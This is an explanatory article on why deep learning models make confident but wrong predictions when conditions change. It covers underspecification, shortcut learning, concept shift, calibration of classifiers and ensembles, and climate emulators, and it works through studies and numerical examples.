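# Why deep learning models give confident wrong answers when conditions change

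## What a good fit establishes and what it leaves open

A deep learning model is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, until its outputs closely match the examples. Such a model can be very accurate on cases like the ones it learned from and badly wrong on others, and its output often gives no sign of the difference. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight climate emulators, which are learned models that imitate a physical system or a physics-based simulation of it. One test made the ocean surface 4 degrees warmer everywhere. Three of the eight emulators predicted that the land would cool, whereas a physics-based model predicts that it would warm more than the sea.

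### Training by average error

Training starts from a list of n examples, each of which pairs an input x with the right answer y. A loss function scores how far the model's output f(x) lies from y, for instance by the square of the difference. An optimisation procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, then changes the weights in small steps so as to lower the average loss:

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

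The average loss covers only the training examples, so a function that gives the right output at every xᵢ minimizes it, whatever the function does on other inputs. A model with few weights has little freedom on those inputs. A straight line, for example, has two weights, so two points determine it. Large neural networks have much more freedom because they are expressive, meaning flexible enough to fit almost any pattern in their training data.

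Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how expressive deep networks are. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they took CIFAR10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog". They then trained ordinary image networks with the same settings as for the true labels. A small Inception network with about 1.65 million weights got 100% of the random training labels right but scored 9.78% on fresh pictures, about what guessing would give with ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and it scored between about 86% and 89% on fresh pictures, depending on which of the usual aids to generalisation they used. On ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception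 network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

A perfect training score went with a useless model in one case and a good one in the other, so a low training error alone doesn't show whether a model has found a valid pattern. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can memorise any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR10 as they prepared it, with three-colour pictures of 28 × 28 pixels, that is about 102,000 weights, roughly a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network.

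With true labels, the networks did well on fresh pictures, so the experiment does not show that they merely memorise. It does undermine an older explanation of that success, that a method generalises because the set of functions it can represent is in effect simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as an open puzzle, because the set is not simple and the networks generalise all the same. Something other than the fit must be steering training towards some functions over others.

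### Held-out data and changes of regime

Practitioners guard against memorising by holding back part of the data, usually chosen at random, and scoring the model on it. These data are called out-of-sample, which means only that they were not used in training. The test is strong within its scope. If a model gets 89% right on 10,000 held-out pictures, the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 10,000), about 0.3 percentage points, however many weights the model has. The same data can be used to check the model's calibration, meaning whether 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right.

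This arithmetic assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the held-out ones, in the same proportions. A random split ensures that the training and held-out data share a source, but not that later data will. If the training data contains a pattern only because of when, where or with what instrument it was collected, the held-out data will contain that pattern too. For example, if one camera took all the training pictures, it also took the test pictures.

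A regime is a set of conditions under which the relations among the variables stay the same. Held-out data from one regime test how well a model works in that regime. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, and data unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. The probability of seeing input x together with answer y is P(x) · P(y | x), the probability of the input times the probability of the answer given that input. Two kinds of shift call for different remedies. Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x), while concept shift changes P(y | x).

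After a covariate shift, some function is still right in both the old and new conditions, but the training data may not be enough to identify it. A concept shift is worse because no fixed function of the same inputs can be right both before and after it.

### Two causes that always moved together

A small example shows how a perfect fit can leave a prediction entirely open. Suppose that the air temperature T over some region depends on the temperature S of the sea surface and on the warming effect C of carbon dioxide, all three expressed as changes in degrees since some starting year:

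T = aS + bC

Suppose also that S, C and T have all risen by the same amount, so that S = C = T in every training example. The model's output is then (a + b)S, which equals T whenever a + b = 1. Infinitely many pairs (a, b) meet that condition, and each gives zero error on the training data and on any held-out data from the same record.

Now raise S by 4 degrees and leave C where it was. The output changes by 4a.

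| a | b | Error on the record | Change in T when S and C both rise by 4 | Change in T when S alone rises by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | +4 | −1 |

In the last row, the ocean warms and the region cools, yet the fit is as good as in any other row. A million more examples with S = C would not rule that row out, but one exact example where S and C differ would show whether it is correct.

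Training nevertheless returns one pair. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it select one of the many functions that fit its data, and here we can work it out. With squared error, gradient descent changes a in proportion to (aS + bC − T) · S and b in proportion to (aS + bC − T) · C. Because S = C, a and b always change by the same amount, so a − b keeps its initial value. If both start at zero, training ends at a = b = 0.5, which is also the perfect fit with the smallest weights, as measured by a² + b². Zhang and colleagues derive the general version of this result for linear models. If training starts instead at a = 0 and b = 1.5, it ends at a = −0.25 and b = 1.25, in the bottom row of the table.

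Choosing the solution with the smallest weights makes the prediction depend on the units used for C, even though changing units adds no information about the climate. If C is recorded on a scale that doubles its original numbers, the smallest-weights solution has a = 0.2, and the warmer ocean adds 0.8 degrees. If the scale halves them instead, a = 0.8 and the increase is 3.2 degrees.

The same problem arises when S and C are only nearly equal. Suppose they typically differ by 0.05 degrees and T has random year-to-year noise of 0.2 degrees. Ordinary regression on 36 annual averages then estimates a with a standard error of about 0.2 / (√36 × 0.05), or 0.67, so the predicted effect of a 4-degree warming is uncertain by about 2.7 degrees either way. Standard regression output includes this standard error, but a network trained to minimise average loss returns a prediction without one.

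If the modeller leaves C out, T = S is the only linear rule that fits. The prediction for a warmer ocean is then unambiguously +4, but it is correct only if a is 1. The ambiguity has turned into a concept shift, because the relation between S and T may change when carbon dioxide no longer rises as the ocean warms. So the kind of shift an event counts as depends partly on which inputs the modeller includes.

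We have outside evidence about a for the real atmosphere. According to *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026), physics-based models warm the air near the surface when the modeller prescribes a warmer ocean, even with carbon dioxide at its pre-industrial level, and such runs reproduce historical global warming. That puts the true value of a well towards the top row. The emulator ACE2-ERA5, which received carbon dioxide as an input, also reproduced the warming trend. A similar emulator without that input struggled to, and Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason. If they are right, ACE2-ERA5 probably reproduced part of the trend by putting weight on carbon dioxide that belonged on the ocean.

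### Two resting states

Systems that unfold in time can open the same gap with only one variable. Take the equation

dx/dt = x − x³

which gives the speed at which x changes for each value of x. The speed is zero at −1, 0 and +1. It is positive between 0 and 1 and negative above 1, so every path that starts above zero ends at +1. Below zero the picture is the mirror image and every path ends at −1. The end states are attractors, and the starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin of attraction.

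If all the training paths start at 0.2 or higher, they move towards +1 and never go below 0.2. A model could then have speed x − x³ from 0.2 upwards and a constant speed of 0.192 below that. (The true speed at 0.2 is 0.192, so the pieces join, and rounding off the corner just below 0.2 would make the model smooth.) This model is exact on every training path and on every held-out path from the same range. When started at −0.5, it climbs steadily, passes 0.2 after about 3.6 units of time and settles at +1, whereas the true system goes from −0.5 to −1.

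A smooth model can send a path from −0.5 to +1 only because the data don't cover the strip between 0 and 0.2. If the model were exact for every x above zero, its speed at zero would also be zero, and no path can cross a resting point. The path could still end somewhere false, such as −3, because data from the positive side don't by themselves determine the speed on the negative side. Knowing the form of the equation closes this gap. If the modeller knows that the speed is a cubic polynomial in x, exact speeds at four different positive values of x determine all four coefficients, and therefore the speed at every negative x.

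Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) generalised both halves of this observation in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. They assume that the system's possible states divide, apart from a set of zero volume, into separate basins of attraction, and that the data come from only some of these basins. The learning method may return any rule of motion with continuous first derivatives, an idealisation of a very large neural network. They exclude systems that are topologically transitive on the unobserved part, meaning that paths lead from any region of it to any other. They count only errors in long-run behaviour, which covers where paths spend their time and what sort of state they end in. The problem is "strictly learnable" if every model with zero error on the observed basins also has zero error on the others.

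Under these assumptions, the problem is provably not strictly learnable. Infinitely many rules of motion have zero error on the observed basins but an error elsewhere that stays above some fixed positive amount, regardless of the loss function.

Their other main theorem concerns SINDy, an algorithm that assembles an equation from a user-supplied list of candidate terms (x, x², x³ and so on). SINDy can recover the whole system from one path in one basin, provided that the list includes the right terms and the path does not itself satisfy an equation in those terms. The sea-surface example fails the second condition because its data satisfied S − C = 0, so having the right terms, S and C, did not help.

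The negative theorem establishes that some models that fit the data perfectly are bad, but it leaves open whether training ever produces one. Göring and colleagues examined this experimentally using the Duffing system, which one can picture as a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. They trained three kinds of model (a recurrent neural network, a reservoir computer and a neural differential equation) on four paths from one valley, repeating the training 50 times for each. All three kinds reproduced the valley they had data from and failed on the other. More data from the first valley did not change the recurrent network's error. The same architectures learned both valleys when trained on paths from both, so the failures were not due to a lack of capacity.

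The researchers then took 20 networks that already modelled both valleys correctly and continued training them on data from only one. The error in that valley hardly changed, but in the other it rose about twenty-fold. Training had moved the networks away from a correct solution. This happened partly because of the recurrent networks' inductive bias. With the small random initial weights that people normally use, they start with a single resting state. Larger initial weights gave richer behaviour but made the networks almost impossible to train. Few researchers could have noticed this, because benchmarks with several attractors appeared only three times in the 59 papers that Göring and colleagues surveyed.

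The Duffing system is tiny and its data were clean, though the pattern recurred in two chaotic systems with up to six variables. Later work from the same laboratory partly solves the problem. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) still call prediction in unseen regimes "essentially unresolved". They attribute part of the failure to an indeterminacy much like that in a + b = 1. When an outside condition such as an infection rate changes in a physical system, usually only a few entries in the equations change with it. A flexible model lets all the entries depend on the condition. The training data determine a few of those dependencies, and errors in the others grow in proportion to the distance from the training range. Trede and colleagues penalise the superfluous dependencies and add a separate parameter for the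 position of the resting states. Models with these constraints made accurate predictions across tipping points, where the long-run behaviour changes in kind, without any data from beyond them.

### Underspecification and shortcuts

Underspecification means that many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the best-known measurements. The researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the same ImageNet pictures with the same settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. On the standard test pictures, their accuracy averaged 0.759, with a standard deviation of 0.001. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 0.197, with a standard deviation of 0.024.

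Pixelation made the spread between the fifty copies 24 times as large. This is underspecification in the strict sense, because the copies differed in ways the standard test could not detect. The average also fell by 56 percentage points, a fall that all the copies shared and that was far larger than the spread. Presumably every seed led to a network that depends on fine detail that pixelation destroys. Comparing the copies with one another would reveal little of the shared fall.

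*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that the seed also affects models built for practical use. One such model detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. On pictures from a type of camera absent from training, the choice of seed made more difference than one would expect from the standard test.

Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks. The 2020 paper gives the example of an epidemic model whose fits agree in the early phase but differ by orders of magnitude at the peak. In the textbook version, each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days, and case numbers initially grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early data therefore determine this difference but not β or D individually. The growth rate is 0.1 per day both with β = 1.1 and D = 1 and with β = 0.15 and D = 20, so the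 early curves coincide. At the peak, however, 0.4% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 30% in the second.

Many models can fit the same training data, and training often returns one that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in that data but isn't connected to it in the way the user assumes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a deliberately simple example, in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes were in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position rather than shape.

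At least three rules solve the original task: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test with the original arrangement can distinguish them. Pictures with the objects in new places can reveal the position rule, and pictures with objects of random sizes can reveal the pixel count, but each test detects only a shortcut that somebody has already thought of. As in the linear example, the inductive bias determined which rule the network learned. The network that learned the position rule was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned that rule.

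In photographs, shortcuts arise without anyone planting them. Cows usually stand on grass, so grass predicts cows, and networks that do well on ordinary pictures fail to recognize a cow at the beach. A network can also label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not fix this, because animals and backgrounds are associated in the world itself, so the association appears in datasets of any size.

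### Observing and intervening

People often ask a model what would happen if somebody changed something. Such a change is called an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. In the usual notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(T | S = s) is the distribution of T among the cases where S happens to equal s, and P(T | do(S = s)) is its distribution when somebody makes S equal to s.

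In the record from the earlier example, anyone who observes that S is 4 degrees higher can infer that C is also 4 degrees higher, and therefore that T is too. All four rows of the table give this correct prediction. But if someone sets S 4 degrees higher while C stays the same, the rows give different predictions for the change in T: +4, +2, 0 and −1. Minimising the average loss over a record favours models that predict correctly from observation, regardless of whether their other predictions are correct. A shortcut is sound for prediction from observation. For example, grass does make a cow more likely, as long as cows stay where they are usually found.

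An intervention sets a variable independently of its usual causes, so it tends to produce combinations of values that are rare or missing in observational data. Collecting more observational data does not supply these combinations. The modeller needs either data from actual interventions or assumptions about what causes what, and those assumptions can be wrong.

The warmer-ocean test is an intervention in this sense, since it raises the sea temperature and changes no other input. Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs because a model can use its steady rise to tell the date, and so learn when particular events happened, such as major El Niños. They point out that this is only partial protection. The ocean has warmed as carbon dioxide rose, so its temperature can stand in for the gas. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) reports an apparent example.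 Most of the eight emulators cool the stratosphere, in line with the record, although nothing in their inputs could cause the cooling. That result will stay right as long as ocean temperature and carbon dioxide rise together. If somebody warms only the ocean, such an emulator may well cool the stratosphere again, even though there would be no physical reason for the cooling.

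## Why confidence follows fit

In the sea-surface example, the model with a = −0.25 predicts that a warmer ocean cools the region by 1 degree. It outputs only the number −1, with no indication that the data also fit other answers. Other kinds of model report a confidence, but training sets it from the same examples as the answers, so it can be reliable under the conditions the data came from and mean little elsewhere.

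### What counts as confidence

A point forecast, such as tomorrow's temperature, doesn't indicate how confident the model is. Squared error scores only the predicted number, so a network trained on it has no output for uncertainty. Some forecasting networks also return a standard deviation to express the uncertainty in their prediction.

A classifier, which sorts inputs into K classes, computes a score z for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

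p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier's confidence is usually the largest of these probabilities. With two classes, it depends only on the gap between the two scores and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 6 gives 99.75%.

A language model uses the same function to assign probabilities to possible next words. It can also write that it is "90% sure", but that statement is generated text like the rest of its answer. An ensemble is a set of forecasts or models run side by side, and users treat the spread between their results as a measure of uncertainty.

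### What training rewards

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, averaged over the training examples:

−(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

With two classes, the loss on a correct answer is 0.127 when the gap between the classes' scores is 2, and 0.0025 when the gap is 6. If the network already gets every training example right, doubling all the weights in its last layer doubles every gap, which lowers the loss on every example without changing any answers. So training can keep raising the network's confidence when there are no training errors left to correct.

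Contradictory examples limit how confident a model becomes. If the training data contains 100 identical inputs and 80 of them have the label A, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 80%. Cross-entropy therefore favours probabilities that match how often each label occurs, as long as the model has to give similar inputs similar answers. But an expressive model can give similar inputs very different answers. Because no two photographs in a collection are quite the same, it can push the probability of each photograph's label towards 100%, even if the labels are random.

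The training loss is an average over the training examples, so it has no term for other inputs. The model's confidence on an unfamiliar input is therefore a by-product of weights that were adjusted to fit the training examples.

### Calibration in the familiar regime

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins according to their confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, then average the differences across bins, giving more weight to fuller ones. If a model is 80% confident in every prediction and right 70% of the time, its calibration error is 10 percentage points.

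Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had a calibration error of 4.85 points. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.53 points, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration got worse as the researchers made networks deeper or wider, and also when they weakened the usual penalty on large weights. They suggested, without claiming proof, that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training lowers the loss further by making the network more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27%, while the cross-entropy on the same pictures, which measures the quality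 of the predicted probabilities, got worse.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number T, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. With T = 3, a gap of 6 between two classes' scores shrinks to 2, and confidence falls from 99.75% to 88%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the answers don't change. This reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 16.53 points to 1.26. Such a large reduction from a single number suggests that the network had inflated its gaps by a similar factor nearly everywhere. Guo and colleagues assumed, however, that the held-out data and the later cases come from the same distribution.

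More recent networks are often underconfident on familiar data. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image models with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 9.4 points because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 1.6 points.

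Overconfidence on familiar data is likely a result of particular training choices, and developers can reverse it. One common technique, label smoothing, lowers the training target for the right class from 100%. If the targets for two classes are 95% and 5%, the loss is lowest when the model's raw scores for them differ by log(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, and any larger gap raises it. But label smoothing adds no loss term for inputs outside the training examples.

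### Far outside the range of the data

We can work out how confidence behaves far from the data for the large family of networks that use ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The possible combinations of these two states across the units divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Within a region, no unit switches state, so each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

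Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, followed the scores along a straight line through these regions. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it later. After finitely many crossings, it stays in one region for good. There the score of class k is

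z_k = α · s_k + c_k

where s_k is the slope of that score in the direction of x and c_k is a constant. The gap between two classes is α times the difference in their slopes, plus a constant. If the class with the steepest slope has no equal, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical linear coefficients within a region. Under that condition, the steepest slope is unique for almost every direction. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it, unless its output is constant.

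Suppose a network has learned from inputs between −1 and 1, and the gap between its two scores is 2x. At x = 1, the edge of the data, its confidence is 88%. At x = 3 it is 99.75%, and at x = 10 the implied chance of error is about two in a billion, although the network saw no examples beyond 1 in training. With temperature scaling at T = 2, confidence would still reach 99.75%, but at x = 6 instead of x = 3.

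ReLU networks and other piecewise linear networks grow more confident far from their training data, but some other architectures don't. A radial basis function network builds its scores from bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so all the scores approach zero and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

The proof also requires inputs that can grow without limit. A price or a concentration can go far outside its training range, but a pixel's brightness has a fixed minimum and maximum. Hein and colleagues still tried the construction on image networks, multiplying pictures of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. When they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, more than 98% of the pictures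 still produced a confidence above 95% in each of the four ordinary networks they tested.

They also gave the CIFAR-10 network photographs of things outside its ten classes. Its average confidence was 94.9% on its own test pictures and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, where every answer was wrong. They then trained another version with an added loss term that penalised confidence on noise pictures. Average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. On house numbers it fell to 32.7%. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much like the training pictures but show other things, it barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%.

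### The drift towards a cautious answer

There is good evidence that confidence often falls on strange inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly different inputs. As the difference grew, measured by how easily a simple classifier could tell the new inputs from the training ones, the networks' outputs tended to move towards a single constant answer. This answer was close to the "optimal constant solution", which gives the lowest average training loss for a model that ignores its input.

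For a classifier, that answer is the class frequencies in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it gives each a probability of 10%, so a model that drifts towards it becomes less confident. For a network that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, that answer is the average label with a large standard deviation.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers, where the weights respond mainly to the few directions in which training inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so they produce weaker signals, which shrink further from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's constants, the numbers it adds at each layer whatever the input, and these yield something close to the optimal constant solution. The researchers prove a version of this for simplified networks.

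The result does not contradict the theorem on ReLU networks, because the inputs depart from the training data in different ways. Multiplying an input by a large number amplifies the signals inside the network. A blurred or redrawn picture has ordinary pixel values but fewer of the patterns that the weights respond to, so the signals weaken. A model of physical or financial quantities is therefore more prone to growing confidence when those quantities leave their historical range, while an image or text classifier will more often become less confident. Its confidence can still be high, however. On house numbers it fell from 94.9% to 80.0%, which is still far above 10%.

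The drift has exceptions. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its output towards the constant answer, but adding speckled noise moved it away, strengthened the internal signals and raised the predicted ages. They suspect that the network used uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, so that specks looked like extreme old age. If they are right, confidence depends less on whether an input is strange than on whether it contains the features that the network relies on. A picture from a new regime can still contain a shortcut feature at full strength.

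The drift can also be useless to the person reading the output. A network trained on squared error drifts towards the average label, which looks like any other forecast. A classifier's drift can go unused too. In one test, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. Always choosing the same one of ten classes scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the inputs became more unusual, whereas a standard classifier, which always gave its most probable class, almost never abstained.

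### How calibration decays as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the classic measurements of calibration under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on test images altered by 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online advertisements, using a dataset of 37 million examples, and simulated change over time by replacing some of the input categories with random ones. They compared several ways of estimating uncertainty, including temperature scaling and ensembles of ten networks with different random initial weights.

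The table gives calibration errors in percentage points. The median is the middle value across the altered versions of a dataset, and a quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile.

| Data | Statistic | Single network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
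| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Ad clicks | Median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Ad clicks | Upper quartile | 13.5 | 14.9 | 14.1 |

Calibration got worse under every method as the shift intensified. Temperature scaling improved calibration on images, though much less under strong corruption, and made it worse on the advertising data. Ensembles did best on images, and five members were enough for most of the gain. A single network with twice as many filters did not match them, so size alone did not explain their advantage. On the advertising data, ensembles mostly ranked advertisements better than the other methods, but their calibration error was no lower than a single network's.

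In another test on DNA sequences, the researchers mixed bacteria from the training classes with bacteria from unknown ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

Newer image models stay better calibrated when conditions change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent models of the time, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated and lost less calibration under shift. Four years later, Hekler and colleagues found that the newer models in their comparison could even become better calibrated under shift. On a second set of test pictures for ImageNet, the newer models' calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' error rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

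Part of this improvement comes from two errors that happen to offset each other. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the models, though by less in the newer ones. A model that starts out underconfident therefore becomes better calibrated before it becomes overconfident. Temperature scaling on familiar data removes that initial underconfidence. For EVA, another of the newer models, it raised the calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth of five levels of corruption and by 3.4 points at the fifth. The ranking of models also did not carry over to medicine. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation.

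Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of scanner or hospital population. The best calibration came from ensembles of networks adapted from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

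All these tests mix changes that are easy to see with changes that are not. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) separated the two in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", from some subtypes of each, and tested them on other subtypes. The pictures were of normal quality, and the broad category was still a valid answer. In their largest dataset, with 25 categories, a ResNet-50 was 91.0% accurate on familiar subtypes and 60.7% accurate on unfamiliar ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%.

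For comparison, they corrupted pictures of the familiar subtypes just enough to cause the same loss of accuracy as the unfamiliar subtypes. Corruption lowered confidence more in all four datasets, by an average of 17.3 percentage points compared with 9.9 for unfamiliar subtypes. This fits the mechanism Kang and colleagues describe. Noise and blur weaken the patterns that the weights respond to, while an unfamiliar animal in a sharp photograph still has fur, eyes and legs. Inside the network, unfamiliar subtypes lay slightly closer to the centres of the known categories than familiar subtypes did.

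Temperature scaling on familiar subtypes reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar ones from 21.7 points to 17.8 in the largest dataset. More varied training data also helped. Categories with many training subtypes, such as dogs with 117, stayed well calibrated, unlike those with few. Increasing the number of training subtypes per category from one to four, while holding the number of pictures constant, reduced the difference in calibration error between unfamiliar and familiar subtypes from 31 points to 23. The comparison with corruption covers only one architecture, trained from scratch. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the difference in the largest dataset from 19.2 points to 12.8, so broader training data can fix part of the problem.

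### When only the right answer changes

If a concept shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, improving the model's confidence estimates cannot reveal it. The model's answer, its softmax probabilities and the spread of an ensemble are all functions of the input, so their distribution stays the same too. For example, a two-class model might give every answer at 90% confidence and be right 90% of the time. If the correct labels swap, the model will give the same answers with the same confidence but be right 10% of the time.

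Only answers from the new regime, or an extra input that distinguishes the regimes, can reveal the change. The extra input is not enough if it had the same value throughout training, because the data then do not determine the effect of changing it, much as the record with S = C did not determine a and b.

More data from the old regime can make matters worse. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, worked this out exactly for ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. In the old regime, the answer is a sum of many input features, weighted by a vector β, plus noise. In the new regime, the weights are different but the inputs are distributed as before. Two numbers describe the change: κ is the length of the new weight vector divided by the length of the old one, and θ is the angle between them.

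Take the simplest case, in which the features are independent and vary equally. With no training data, the penalty keeps all coefficients at zero, and the model predicts zero for every input. Measured in units of the squared length of β, its error in the new regime is κ². With unlimited data from the old regime, the model learns β exactly, and the error becomes

1 − 2κ·cos θ + κ²

Learning from the old regime therefore helps only if κ·cos θ is greater than 1/2. If all the weights shrink to 80% of their old values, training on old data lowers the error from 0.64 to 0.04. If they shrink to 40%, it raises the error from 0.16 to 0.36. When all the weights are of similar size and some features keep their effect while the rest lose it completely, old data help only if more than half of the features keep it.

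When some features vary less than others, error in a new regime can fall and then rise as a model learns from more examples. The model needs more data to learn the effect of a feature that varies little. If only these effects change between regimes, the model first learns mostly about features whose effects stay the same, and later about those whose effects change. Nguyen and colleagues saw similar patterns in small transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples in their input, and in classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing.

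Their formula also separates the error into bias and variance. Variance measures how much the predictions would differ if the noise in the training answers had been different. The change of regime affects only the bias. Variance shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, and so does any standard error based on it. So a modeller who keeps adding data from the old regime can report less and less uncertainty while the error in the new regime rises.

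### Why an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble adds something that a single model cannot supply, namely disagreement. For two classes, *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives the standard way to separate it from the doubt within each member:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

H is the entropy, a measure of doubt that is 0 for a certain answer and 0.69 for an even split between two classes. If one member gives a class 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and the total doubt is 0.69, of which 0.37 is disagreement. If both give it 50%, the total is the same but the disagreement is zero. If both give 99% to the wrong class, the total is only 0.06 and the disagreement is zero.

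Members often agree in this last way because they usually learn from the same data, with the same loss, architecture and inductive bias. In the sea-surface example, gradient descent ends at a + b = 1 and preserves the initial difference between a and b. If each member's initial weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.05, the members' predictions for an ocean 4 degrees warmer cluster around +2, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 degrees. If the true value of a is 1, the right answer is +4. The error is about 14 times the spread, and the spread depends only on the size of the initial weights. Initial weights ten times smaller would make the spread ten times narrower around the same wrong answer.

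*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) presents a general theory of disagreement among the members of an ensemble. If the training objective determines a single best predictor, all members converge to it and stop disagreeing, even though something about the problem may remain unknown. If the objective does not determine a single best predictor, the disagreement is noise left over from the initial weights, and the training settings determine its scale. Real ensembles fall between these two idealised cases.

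Several recent experiments found this kind of false agreement. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that learn from graphs of linked points. Ensemble members with different initial weights converged to very similar predictions. Under covariate shift their errors grew, but the ensemble improved the logarithmic loss by less than 3%. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. It can detect an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to disagree about it.

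Ensemble members are less likely to disagree when they share components. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied an ensemble of three world models, which predict how an environment will develop. All three used the same frozen encoder to process their inputs, so if the encoder discards a difference between inputs, no member can detect it. The spread of their predictions rose modestly when the inputs changed, by a factor of 1.13 when the researchers changed the appearance of the scene and by 1.24 to 1.28 when they substituted a different history.

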